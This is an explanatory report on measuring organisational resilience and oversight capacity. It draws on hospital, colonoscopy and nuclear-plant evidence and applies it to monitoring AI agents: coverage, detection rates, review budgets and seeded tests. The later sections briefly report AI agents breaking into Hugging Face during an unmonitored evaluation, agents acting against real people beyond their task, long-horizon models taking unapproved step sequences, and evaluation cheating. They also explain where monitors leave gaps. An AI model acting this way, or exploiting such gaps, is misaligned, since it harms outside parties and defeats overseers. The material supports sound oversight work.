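The grid has had mixed results in practice. *Measuring Resilience Potentials* reports a pilot at an Australian road transport company with over 600 staff. The researchers gave 26 middle managers and supervisors a paper survey of 29 questions, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as the possible answers, and 15 returned it. "Yes" made up 83% of answers about learning, 77% about responding, 53% about anticipating and 41% about monitoring.

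Managers answered "don't know" to 58% of the monitoring questions, so the low monitoring score does not mean they thought the company monitored badly. A chart of "yes" answers does not separate managers who don't know from those who say the monitoring is absent. The difference matters because a manager who does not know what the company monitors is unlikely to act on it. The "yes" answers also need careful interpretation. All 15 managers said the company learned lessons from things that went wrong, but only nine said workers had the motivation and time to write reports.

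In *The resilient potential behaviours in an Internal Medicine Department* (2022), Safi, Thude and colleagues used the grid twice, which is rarer. They built a questionnaire for a Danish hospital department from interviews with its staff, then had two panels of experts shorten it. Nurses, physicians and middle managers rated the department on a five-point scale in January 2021 (44 responses) and February 2022 (36 responses).

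| Potential | Mean rating, 2021 | Mean rating, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | 2.82 | 2.66 |
| Monitor | 3.09 | 2.96 |
| Learn | 2.94 | 2.75 |
| Anticipate | 2.83 | 2.69 |

All four ratings fell during a year of covid-19, a reorganisation and a nurses' strike. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, each fall is less than twice its standard error, so chance could explain any one of them. The researchers concluded that the department had performed as required under varying conditions. Staff ratings alone cannot establish that, and the chief consultant described long waiting lists.

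The survey was more useful for finding particular problems. Nurses rated their ability to take over one another's work as low, and staff explained in later discussions that when one specialised nurse was ill, the others often could not fill in. Workshop participants proposed ensuring that at least two or three nurses could perform the tests. The department was able to identify this problem without waiting for an accident. However, some questions went to the wrong people. Frontline staff had to rate the department's planning for the future, which was mostly their managers' job.

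The third case is from Japan, where nuclear plants added a great deal of emergency equipment after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Sakuda and Kitamura (2019), in *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for Facilitating Safety Consciousness of Nuclear Power Plant*, worried that staff would come to rely on this equipment and lose the flexibility to handle situations their procedures didn't cover. They first tried the grid with two colleagues who had been plant operators. The two saw no need for the grid and believed that existing procedures covered every class of accident, including damage to the reactor core.

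Sakuda and Kitamura modified the grid three times. They first limited the questions to events that could lead to a severe accident. They then gave operators mainly the questions on responding and monitoring, and gave the safety division, which writes the procedures, mainly those on learning and anticipating. In the last version, they asked people to name a situation in which they would have serious difficulty doing their job. They then asked what caused the difficulty, why nobody had removed the cause, and whether anybody could.

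Engineers at the Takahama plant received the last version well and said it made them more aware of weak points. These impressions do not show that the plant became safer. But changing the question was a good idea, because people who trust their procedures can easily rate themselves as ready and would find it harder to dismiss a request to name the situation they would least like to face.

### How far to trust the ratings

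A questionnaire can be reliable, meaning it gives consistent answers, without being valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to. The best evidence that the grid is reliable comes from *Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals*, by Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues. They gave a version about staff safety to 404 workers at three Portuguese hospitals. After they removed 18 of the 47 questions, the answers fell into four groups that matched Hollnagel's potentials, and answers within each group were consistent with one another.

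This support is limited. The study used the same answers to find the four groups and to confirm them, so the result still needs testing on new respondents. Consistent answers could also partly reflect how people feel about their employer, since someone who is unhappy at work may give low ratings on every question. The study also did not check whether hospitals or departments with higher ratings had fewer injuries.

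Such checks are largely missing from research on the grid. Safi, Thude and colleagues (2022), in *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare*, reviewed 12 studies found in a 2021 search. All 12 identified areas for improvement, but only two reported that anyone had made the improvements, and only one had repeated the assessment. None systematically measured the benefits. Safi and colleagues also criticise studies that average answers without showing that the questions belong together. In one such study, 23 questions were about responding and only three about anticipating.

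Researchers can compare answers to a safety questionnaire with later events. Fogarty and Shardlow gave a different questionnaire to 680 employees of 14 Australian road transport companies and collected accident rates, compensation costs and lost hours over the following months. They found small but reliable relationships between the answers and these outcomes. Until somebody does this for the grid, a high rating there mainly shows that staff think well of their organisation's ability to cope.

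There is already reason to doubt such opinions about AI oversight. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a defect in an agent's code were confident in their work. A reviewer who does not notice harmful actions has no obvious reason to give a low rating.

### Leveson's criticism of Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel built a wider theory around these ideas. He called the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong "Safety-I", and it leads people to study failures. "Safety-II" leads them to study everyday success instead, because it takes safety to mean as many things as possible going right.

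Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who has worked in safety engineering for decades, thinks the division is badly mistaken. Her *Safety III* (2020) argues that Safety-I is a straw man, because she has never come across an industry that works that way. She says engineers have always tried to prevent accidents as well as learn from them. She later gave the example of hospitals, which do not wait for a crisis before introducing infection control.

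Her second objection is that "going right" and "going wrong" are too vague and are not opposites. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant that meets its production quota while releasing toxic chemicals. What goes right and what goes wrong can therefore increase together. This is a serious problem for Hollnagel's 2010 claim that if more things go right, fewer will go wrong, which follows only if the total number of things stays the same. If the organisation in the running example doubled its agents' work and the error rate did not change, 99,990 more actions would go right each day and 10 more would do harm.

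Leveson also distrusts learning from success. A long period without losses can convince people that risk has fallen when it has not, and they may then become less careful. She proposes identifying hazards, which are system states that can lead to losses, and designing the whole system to control them. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it seems to leave safety to the people operating the system.

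Resilience engineers reply that no designer can foresee everything, so people will have to adapt whether or not the design allows for it. Anderson and colleagues argue that hospital procedures cannot anticipate every way competing demands interact. Hollnagel did not want to abandon the study of failure. Leveson acknowledges that Hollnagel's book ends by recommending existing practices alongside Safety-II, although she finds this puzzling after 200 pages of criticism.

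Leveson's argument about definitions is stronger, and a count of successful actions would be a poor measure of AI safety. The two sides disagree less about adaptation than they seem to. Leveson's approach also calls for systems that let people be flexible and handle unexpected events, and a resilient response often depends on something a designer provided, such as the hospital's spare generator.

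### Questions for an organisation that runs AI agents

The grid is more useful for choosing questions than for getting trustworthy answers. An organisation could adapt the grid's four potentials to AI oversight and use tests to answer the questions wherever possible.

| Potential | Question about the AI deployment | Related capacity measures |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | If an agent began deleting customer records tonight, who could stop it, how soon, and could they restore the records? | Reviewer bandwidth, escalation latency, rollback speed |
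| Monitor | Which of the agents' actions can nobody see, and how would the organisation notice that its oversight was getting worse? | Monitor coverage, detection rate, review load |
| Learn | After overseers missed a harmful action, what changed, and would they catch a similar one now? | None directly |
| Anticipate | How will the next model, tool or permission affect the organisation's ability to see and undo what its agents do? | None directly |

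The questions about responding and monitoring largely match coverage, bandwidth, latency and rollback. Those four capacities describe how well oversight works at the time of the test and do not cover learning or anticipation. An organisation could do well on all four while repeating old mistakes, or while preparing to deploy a model that its monitors cannot handle.

Learning is the easier of the two to test. The organisation can turn each harmful action that its overseers missed into several seeded tests and report what share the overseers now catch. The tests should include variations on the original, because overseers may remember a famous failure. A count of completed incident reviews would not show whether the overseers had learned from them.

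Anticipation is harder to measure, because nobody can test a response to a problem that nobody has thought of. Recording forecasts would partly solve this. Before replacing a model, the organisation could predict how the detection rate and the number of flags will change, then compare its predictions with the results of seeded tests on the new model. Repeated large errors would show that the organisation does not understand how changes to its agents affect its oversight. It could also adapt the Japanese plant's question by asking its own engineers which agent action would be hardest for them to undo, and why nobody has fixed that yet.

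## Whether capacity measures predict harm: evidence from medicine and nuclear power

Testing an organisation's oversight produces scores, such as the share of seeded examples that its reviewers catch. The scores are useful only if organisations that score well go on to cause less harm. Researchers can check this in medicine, where hospitals count deaths and registries record cancers. Nuclear regulators have long measured readiness for accidents, but there have been very few accidents to compare their measurements with.

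### Failure to rescue

Some patients develop a complication after surgery, such as pneumonia or sepsis. Failure to rescue is the share of those patients who die. Staff can often treat complications if they notice them early, so the rate should reflect how well a hospital responds to them.

*Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2009) studied 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007. The patients came from more than 150 hospitals, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. The researchers divided the hospitals into five groups by death rate, adjusted for how ill their patients were.

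| | Lowest-mortality hospitals | Highest-mortality hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

Patients were about twice as likely to die in the worst hospitals, but slightly less likely to have a complication. A hospital's complication rate was therefore almost useless for predicting a patient's risk of dying there.

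The last two rows also suggest where improvement would help most. Multiplying them shows that about 3.9% of all patients in the worst hospitals died after a major complication. If those hospitals had matched the best ones at preventing major complications, the figure would have been about 3.5%. If they had instead matched the best ones at saving patients who had a major complication, it would have been about 2.3%, a reduction nearly four times as large. This estimate is rough and leaves out patients who died with no recorded major complication, who account for over 40% of deaths in both groups. Some of those patients may have had an unrecorded one.

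The study is weaker evidence that failure to rescue predicts deaths. The researchers ranked hospitals by death rate, and deaths after complications are a large part of that rate, so the hospitals were bound to differ in failure to rescue too. The informative result is that complication rates hardly differed. The death and rescue rates also came from the same patients, so the study cannot show that a hospital's rescue rate in one year predicts its deaths in the next.

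Failure to rescue is also a count of deaths, so a hospital learns its rate only after patients have died. An earlier warning would have to come from measuring whatever makes rescue possible. Previous research had suggested that nurse staffing and intensive-care specialists might matter, and Ghaferi and colleagues called for more work on how hospitals are organised.

Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. In *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, 13.6% of injured patients with complications died in high-mortality hospitals, compared with 7.4% in low-mortality ones, although several complications were more common in the high-mortality group. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany* reports that the German hospitals that did the most liver and bile-duct surgery had about the same complication rates as the others. After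 major operations, however, 21% of their patients with complications died, compared with 29% in the hospitals that did the least.

Ranking individual hospitals is harder. Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, examined 41,506 Swiss patients with serious complications, of whom 17.6% died. Among the 61 hospitals with at least 100 such patients, the odds of death, adjusted for patients' measured risks, were 3.1 times as high in the worst hospital as in the best.

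Differences between hospitals nevertheless explained only about 3.4% of the variation in who died. These two results are compatible because a patient's survival depends mostly on their condition, but a modest hospital effect adds up over thousands of patients. The researchers estimated that worse-than-average performance could account for 1,045 deaths over five years, or about 15% of the total. But only 32 of the 61 hospitals kept the same classification (better than expected, as expected or worse) in all three statistical models they tried.

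Schwappach and colleagues say they have no reliable way to separate true performance from differences in patients and in record-keeping. A hospital that records more mild complications will lower its failure-to-rescue rate without saving more patients. The researchers cite an American study in which hospitals that reported better safety practices detected more complications and had lower failure-to-rescue rates. Either better care or fuller records could explain that result. An organisation that reported the share of its AI agents' rule violations that it contained could likewise improve its figure by recording more trivial violations.

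### Adenoma detection rate

The best evidence that a capacity measure can predict harm comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of screening colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one laboratory-confirmed adenoma or cancer. A doctor can know this rate years before a missed growth harms anybody.

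In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014) studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 doctors at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, an American healthcare organisation. They found 712 cancers that appeared between six months and ten years after a patient's colonoscopy. In the table, 10,000 person-years could mean 1,000 patients followed for ten years each.

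| Doctor's detection rate | Later cancers per 10,000 person-years | Adjusted risk, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4–19.1% | 9.8 | 1.00 |
| 19.1–23.9% | 8.6 | 0.93 |
| 23.9–28.4% | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 28.4–33.5% | 7.0 | 0.70 |
| 33.5–52.5% | 4.8 | 0.52 |

Each extra percentage point of detection was associated with a 3% lower risk of a later cancer and a 5% lower risk of a fatal one. These reductions compound, so ten extra points correspond to about a 26% lower risk of cancer (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

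Several features make this evidence convincing. Detection rates varied widely, and the risk of cancer fell steadily as the rates rose. The cancer data came from registries, so a careless doctor could not improve the result by missing cancers. A doctor's detection rate on screening examinations also predicted cancers after colonoscopies done for other reasons, such as investigating symptoms, which suggests that the rate reflects a general skill.

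The result could still be confounded. Corley and colleagues could not adjust for how well patients had cleared their bowels beforehand or how much of the bowel the doctor examined. Doctors who find more adenomas may also remove them more completely, in which case training other doctors only to spot more would bring less benefit than the table suggests. The researchers calculated each doctor's rate over the whole study period, so it included some colonoscopies done after the cancers it was supposed to predict. They called for studies of whether raising a doctor's rate improves outcomes.

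*Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program*, a later study of 172,536 people who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, supports the same conclusion. Hospitals with low detection rates examined 22% of the patients but accounted for 45% of the later cancers, while hospitals with high rates examined 29% and accounted for 12%. The average hospital's detection rate roughly doubled between 2004 and 2019, and later cancers fell by 70% between 2004 and 2018. Better detection may well have caused much of that fall, but other parts of the programme could have improved too.

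Professional societies had recommended minimum detection rates of 25% for male patients and 15% for female patients. Corley and colleagues found no level at which the benefit of a higher rate stopped, so reporting only whether doctors met the minimum would have hidden large differences among those who did.

Nobody knew how many adenomas each doctor had missed, but the measure works without that number because doctors see broadly similar patients and a laboratory confirms what they find. An organisation could compare people who review AI agents' actions in a similar way if it assigned them cases at random. If one reviewer found confirmed harm in 1% of cases and the others averaged 3%, that reviewer would probably be missing some. Counting unconfirmed flags would not work, because a reviewer could raise the count by flagging harmless actions.

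### Emergency drills at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated power plants on a set of performance indicators since 2000. Green means that a plant needs only routine oversight, while white, yellow and red represent increasingly serious problems. Three indicators cover how well a plant could respond to an emergency. NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the thresholds that took effect in January 2025:

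| Indicator | What the plant reports | White | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill performance | Share of key emergency tasks that staff did accurately and on time over two years | Below 90% | Below 70% |
| Drill participation | Share of key responders who took part in a drill, exercise or real event over two years | Below 80% | Below 60% |
| Equipment readiness | Times in a quarter that a facility or equipment failure left an important emergency function unavailable for over 168 hours, with no substitute arrangement | 1 or more | 3 or more |

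The key tasks in the first row are classifying the emergency, notifying outside authorities and recommending how to protect the public. Both drills and real emergencies count. None of the three indicators has a red band, because the NRC had no basis for linking a particular score to a level of risk that would require a plant to shut down.

The NRC rejected an indicator for emergency training because completing a course does not ensure that people perform well. Drill participation has the same weakness, and the industry objected to that indicator partly for this reason. The NRC kept it because a plant could otherwise send the same well-rehearsed team to every drill. A responder's participation counts only if the plant also includes that drill's results in its performance score. Together, the two indicators can show that at least 80% of key responders have taken part recently and that the plant's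 teams got at least 90% of the key tasks right. An AI company that ran seeded tests only on its best reviewers would likewise need to pair their scores with a measure of how many of its reviewers had been tested.

The third indicator is new and replaced a straightforward capacity measure. Until 2025, plants reported the share of their warning sirens that worked in regular tests. The NRC changed the indicator because local authorities were expected to move to a national alert system. The new one starts the 168-hour clock when staff discover a fault, so undiscovered faults do not count. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bimonthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the NRC was assessing how well the new indicator worked.

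The 90% threshold for drill performance has a weak scientific basis. NRC staff used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 to estimate that plants had failed 51 of 1,410 key tasks in exercises, a success rate of 96%. They assumed that plants had succeeded wherever inspectors reported no problem, the same assumption that makes incident counts unreliable. They then took the square root of the average success rate, called the result (9.7 points) a standard deviation, subtracted it from the average and rounded up to 90%.

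The NRC document concedes that this may not be rigorous. A plant faces about 120 such tasks in two years. If the tasks were independent and each had a 96% chance of success, the standard deviation of the plant's score would be under two percentage points, and a score of 90% would be far below the normal range. The tasks are not actually independent, because one badly run drill can produce several failures, but the threshold is still lenient.

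The NRC tested the drill indicator on data from 70 plants. The plants it flagged were generally the ones whose emergency preparedness the regulator already thought was getting worse. This agreement with inspectors does not show that plants with better drill scores protect the public better, and American reactors have had too few serious accidents to test this.

The ratings also barely distinguish between plants. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top overall category for 2025. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that every indicator worse than green between 2015 and 2024 involved disturbances to plant operation, which implies that no plant fell below green on emergency preparedness in those ten years. Every plant may have been well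 prepared, or the thresholds may have been too easy to meet. Either would produce green ratings, but the percentages behind the colours could help to show which is true.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from cracked tubes and eaten through about six inches of carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel liner. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission team found that signs of the corrosion had been present since at least 1998.

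According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top-performing plants. On the same day, the agency reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

Part of the explanation is that no indicator measured the condition of the vessel lid. Excellent drill scores would have been accurate but irrelevant, because drills test what staff do after an emergency begins. The most relevant indicator tracks reactor coolant leaks, but it covers only "identified" leakage, so a leak that nobody had traced might not affect it. It also turns white only when leakage exceeds half the legal limit, and a slow leak can corrode steel for years without approaching that level.

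The rating also drew on inspections, which had a better chance of finding the problem. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognise their importance. An NRC task force also found that the agency had not considered all the available information when it assessed the plant. In terms of the five steps of containment, people had seen the problem, but nobody had confirmed that it was dangerous. A seeded test might have revealed this weakness beforehand, for example by showing inspectors photographs of boric acid deposits from other plants and asking what they would do.

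The NRC is now relying on good results to justify inspecting less. King notes that emergency reactor shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s and that events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60%. Staff used these trends to support a 38% cut in routine inspection hours, which the NRC has since announced. Emergency shutdowns are hard to miss, so their decline is probably real. But the second count includes damaged equipment that has not yet caused an accident, as at Davis-Besse, and someone has to find such damage before it can be counted. The staff also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the problem that inspectors had misjudged at Davis-Besse.

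### Keeping both kinds of indicator

The oil and chemical industries have a four-tier framework that covers both outcomes and safeguards. The American Petroleum Institute first published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754 (API 754).

| Tier | What it covers | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of dangerous material with serious consequences | Outcome |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Outcome |
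| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve opening or an inspection finding that a vessel wall is too thin | Near misses and some capacity |
| 4 | Operating discipline, such as finishing inspections and emergency drills on schedule | Mostly activity |

A corroded reactor lid would belong in the third tier, but only if someone inspected it. The fourth tier is less useful than its place in the scheme suggests, because it mostly records activity. The first two tiers are meant for public reporting and the other two mainly for each site's own use, so outsiders see only some of the data.

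A company that collects all four at many sites can check whether sites with poor results in the lower tiers go on to have more releases, which it couldn't do with either type of measure alone. If they don't, it should look for better indicators.

### Conditions for a good capacity measure

The medical and nuclear cases suggest that a capacity measure should meet three conditions. It should test how well people or equipment perform. Scores should differ between organisations, because a score that everyone achieves cannot identify the weak ones. And there should be evidence that better scores go with less harm.

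| Measure | Tests performance | Varies | Checked against harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to rescue | Yes, on real patients | Yes, though rankings are fragile | Not separately, since it counts deaths |
| Adenoma detection rate | Yes, on real patients | Yes, from 7.4% to 52.5% | Yes, against later cancers |
| Drill performance | Yes, mostly in drills | Hardly, when reported as colours | No, only against regulators' opinions |
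| Drill participation | No | Hardly, when reported as colours | No |

A measure can meet all three conditions and still miss a danger outside its scope. The adenoma detection rate, for example, does not measure how often a doctor injures a patient during the examination. The rate can also go out of date, for instance if doctors lose skill by relying on AI to spot growths.

Nobody has yet checked a measure of AI oversight against later harm in this way. Seeded tests meet the first condition, but there is no evidence that companies that catch 90% of their planted examples suffer less harm than companies that catch 60%. The case for such measures currently depends on the colonoscopy results and the reasonable argument that a harmful action has to be caught before anyone can contain it.

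A large organisation could test for itself whether catch rates predict harm. Suppose the organisation in the running example had 20 review teams and assigned its agents' actions to them at random. It could measure each team's catch rate with seeded tests, then spend six months counting the damage that got past each team. At 10 harmful actions a day, each team would face about 90 in that time, enough to tell a very good team from a very bad one. Random assignment would also avoid most of the confounding found in the hospital studies, where some doctors and hospitals have sicker patients.

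The damage would be hard to find. If the teams reported their own misses, the weakest would look best, because harm they overlooked the first time would also be missing from their reports. Corley and colleagues solved this problem with cancer registries. An organisation could use customers' complaints and broken systems, but those would not reveal less visible harm, such as a leaked file. Experts could re-examine a random sample of past actions, but this would be slow because only one in 10,000 is harmful. They would need to concentrate on the kinds of action most likely to do damage.

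## Monitor coverage and detection

Coverage and the detection rate measure the first two steps of containment, which are seeing a harmful action and flagging it. A company can report either figure accurately and still mislead its customers.

### Choosing a denominator

Coverage is a simple fraction:

coverage = activity the monitor reads ÷ all activity

Monitor coverage is hard to measure because activity has no natural unit. A company can count sessions, actions, computing use, or actions weighted by the harm they could do.

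Suppose the organisation in the running example carries out its 100,000 daily actions in 2,000 sessions. Its monitor reads 1,990 ordinary sessions, which contain 95,000 actions. It does not read the other ten, which are long research jobs of 500 actions each. These jobs use a larger model with administrator rights. Each of their actions uses five times as much computing as an ordinary action, and the organisation estimates that it could do twenty times as much damage. In the table, an ordinary action counts as one unit of computing and one unit of possible harm.

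| What the organisation counts | Monitored | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,990 | 2,000 | 99.5% |
| Actions | 95,000 | 100,000 | 95% |
| Computing use | 95,000 | 120,000 | 79% |
| Actions weighted by possible harm | 95,000 | 195,000 | 49% |

All four figures correctly describe the same monitor on the same day. The last is closest to what a customer wants to know, but it depends on the factor of twenty, which is a guess. With a factor of ten, coverage would be 66%. Counting every action equally is also a guess, and probably a worse one, since it treats reading a file as being as dangerous as deleting a database. A company can avoid most of the disagreement over how to weight actions by reporting coverage separately for each kind of deployment and each level of permission.

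The numerator needs a definition too. An action might count as covered if it was logged, even if no monitor read the log, or if it was eligible for monitoring, even if no monitor processed it. It might also count if a monitor received the action but not the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand. A coverage figure should specify which of these it includes.

Estimates of OpenAI's monitoring coverage depend heavily on which traffic is counted. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly from unusual or local set-ups. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports estimates made in October by METR, an outside evaluator. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had been eligible for monitoring, but only roughly 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents that used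 OpenAI's stronger models through a programming interface. The figures are compatible because they have different denominators, but a reader who saw only the March figure could easily have thought it covered everything OpenAI's agents did.

The denominator is also hard to measure, because a company cannot count traffic that it does not know about. If an engineer runs an agent on a laptop and the company has no record of it, the agent's actions will be missing from both halves of the fraction, and coverage will look better than it is. Two checks would help:

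- The company can compare the volume of text its monitor has processed with an independent total, such as the computing bill. A bill for 10 billion units of text against 9 billion in the monitor's records would mean that a tenth of the activity is missing.
- It can start harmless, specially marked sessions from every kind of set-up its staff use, then see which ones appear in the monitor's records.

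The second check is a seeded test of coverage. It can reveal gaps that no coverage report would include, but only in set-ups that someone thought to try.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's monitoring was reportedly not running in that evaluation. OpenAI's account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations.

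Nobody had switched on the monitor for this evaluation, so its detection rate, the share of harmful actions it flags among those it reads, made no difference. The March figure for coding traffic was not relevant either, because it covered a different kind of work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had similar trouble. It reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, which went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of this work, including monitoring evaluations in real time.

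A measure of monitor coverage that leaves evaluations out of its denominator may exclude some of the riskiest activity in the company, because evaluations of dangerous abilities give agents difficult goals and sometimes powerful tools. An organisation might understandably leave evaluations out of its monitoring, since they run in a supposedly isolated environment and the agents are supposed to misbehave a little, so a monitor would raise many alerts about behaviour that the testers had asked for.

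Such concentration of risk also makes it unreliable to multiply coverage by the detection rate, a common shortcut for estimating the share of all harmful actions that are flagged. The shortcut works only if monitors cover harmful actions at the same rate as harmless ones. With 95% coverage and an 80% detection rate, the organisation in the running example would expect to flag 7.6 of its 10 harmful actions a day. If five of the ten took place in the unmonitored research jobs, it would expect to flag only four.

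### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Once a monitor reads an action, it can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful action or flag a harmless one. There is a rate for each:

detection rate = harmful actions flagged ÷ harmful actions within coverage

false alarm rate = harmless actions flagged ÷ harmless actions within coverage

Technical papers often report the miss rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate.

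In the running example, the monitor reads 95,000 actions a day and flags 0.2% of them, producing 190 alerts. If coverage is the same for harmful and harmless actions, it reads 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones on an average day. The example assumes a detection rate of 80%.

| Average day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 7.6 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Harmless actions | 182.4 | 94,808.1 | 94,990.5 |
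| All actions | 190 | 94,810 | 95,000 |

The monitor flags just 0.19% of harmless actions, but only 7.6 of the 190 alerts (4%) are real, so a reviewer will see 24 false alerts for every real one.

This happens because harmful actions are so rare. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = hD ÷ (hD + (1 − h)F)

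If the harmful share of traffic, h, is one in 10,000, even a tiny false positive rate, F, produces far more false alerts than true ones, because F applies to nearly all the traffic and the detection rate, D, applies only to the harmful share.

Safer agents make this worse. If the agents became ten times more reliable and the monitor stayed the same, there would be one harmful action a day instead of ten. The monitor would still raise about 183 alerts a day, but only 0.4% would be real. Reviewers would see a real case about every 32 hours, after about 240 false alarms, and may well have stopped reading carefully by then.

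### Detection at a fixed review budget

A monitor that flags everything has a 100% detection rate, so a detection rate means little without the number of alerts that people can review.

Most monitors give each action a suspicion score, and the organisation sets the threshold above which the monitor raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more harm but produces more alerts. The table below gives invented results for three thresholds. The results assume that reviewers can read 190 alerts a day and, when there are more, choose which to read at random.

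| Threshold | Alerts a day | Detection rate | Harmful actions flagged | Harmful actions that a reviewer reads about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 60% | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Medium | 190 | 80% | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Loose | 1,900 | 95% | 9.0 | 0.9 |

The loose setting has the best detection rate but by far the worst result, because reviewers read only a tenth of the alerts. If they read the most suspicious alerts first, they would only match the medium setting, seeing the same 190 alerts and the same 7.6 harmful actions.

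A more useful measure starts from a fixed number of alerts. If reviewers can handle 190 a day, the organisation ranks all the day's actions by how suspicious they look, takes the top 190, and reports what share of the harmful actions is among them. This practice comes from research on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their operators. Evaluations in that field fix in advance how much people can review, then compare monitors at that limit.

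The alert budget should reflect reviewer bandwidth, meaning the number of alerts people can examine properly. If a company tests its monitor at 190 alerts a day but has staff to read only 60, the detection rate it reports assumes more reviewers than it has.

### What counts as one detection

Harm often comes from a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a model can work on its own for long periods, each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole session.

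A monitor's detection rate depends on whether it is calculated by action or by episode. If an agent copies a confidential database in 40 small steps and a monitor flags only the last one, the detection rate is 2.5% by action and 100% by episode. The episode is usually the better unit, because a reviewer who opens one alert will probably see the rest of the episode. But an alert on the fortieth step arrives after the agent has copied the data, so reports of the rate by episode should also give the time to detection.

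Detection rates can be compared between companies, or between years at one company, only if they use the same unit. Reports of a detection rate should therefore include the unit, the number of alerts and the kinds of harm in the test.

### Three ways to estimate detection

Nobody knows how many harmful actions a monitor missed in ordinary traffic, so an organisation has to plant harmful cases, reuse old ones, or search a sample of what the monitor let pass. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits of current internal traffic, so a large company can evidently do all three.

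In a seeded test, the organisation creates fake records of an agent taking the actions the organisation most fears, plants them without telling reviewers which they are, and notes where in the review process each one stops. Nothing harmful needs to happen. Someone must keep a list of the fake records so that nobody shuts down a real system in response to one.

A seeded test is the only one of these methods that can cover disasters that have never happened, but its weakness is that the cases are invented. It adds little work for reviewers. Fifty planted cases over a month would add less than 1% to the 5,700 alerts that the reviewers in the running example see in that time.

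**Replays of recorded incidents** test a monitor on something an agent really did. The simpler version runs the old record through the current monitor. The more ambitious version rebuilds the situation and lets the agent act in it again. OpenAI used the second version before it restored access to its long-running model. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reported that its new safeguards caught considerably more than before. It judged everything they missed to be low severity.

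OpenAI notes that a rerun may not repeat the original misbehaviour, because of randomness and because nobody can rebuild the situation perfectly. If a rerun produces no alert, either the monitor missed misbehaviour or the agent behaved well. Someone has to read the new record to find out which, and only reruns in which the agent misbehaved belong in the denominator of the detection rate.

Old records avoid that problem, but they contain only incidents that somebody noticed, which are likely to be the conspicuous ones. If the monitor found many of them, the test partly compares the monitor with its own past detections. Engineers may also have adjusted the monitor after those incidents, in which case a good result shows that they fixed known problems but is weak evidence that the monitor would catch new ones.

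In October 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitoring flagged 79.6% of recorded incidents as urgent, and about 91% at the broadest alert level. Roughly one incident in nine got only a non-urgent alert. Whether those alerts would have helped depends on how many others arrive at that level and whether anybody reads them. The remaining 9% or so got no alert and came to light some other way. The share without an alert could well be higher among incidents that never came to light.

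To account for the same bias, AISI tested a monitor that detects cheating in evaluations against examples that people had identified by hand, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed. AISI then treated its totals as lower bounds on the number of cheating attempts.

**Random audits of unflagged traffic.** Experts examine a random sample of actions that the monitor passed and count the harmful ones. This is the only method that tests directly for unknown failures in real work, but it is limited by sample size.

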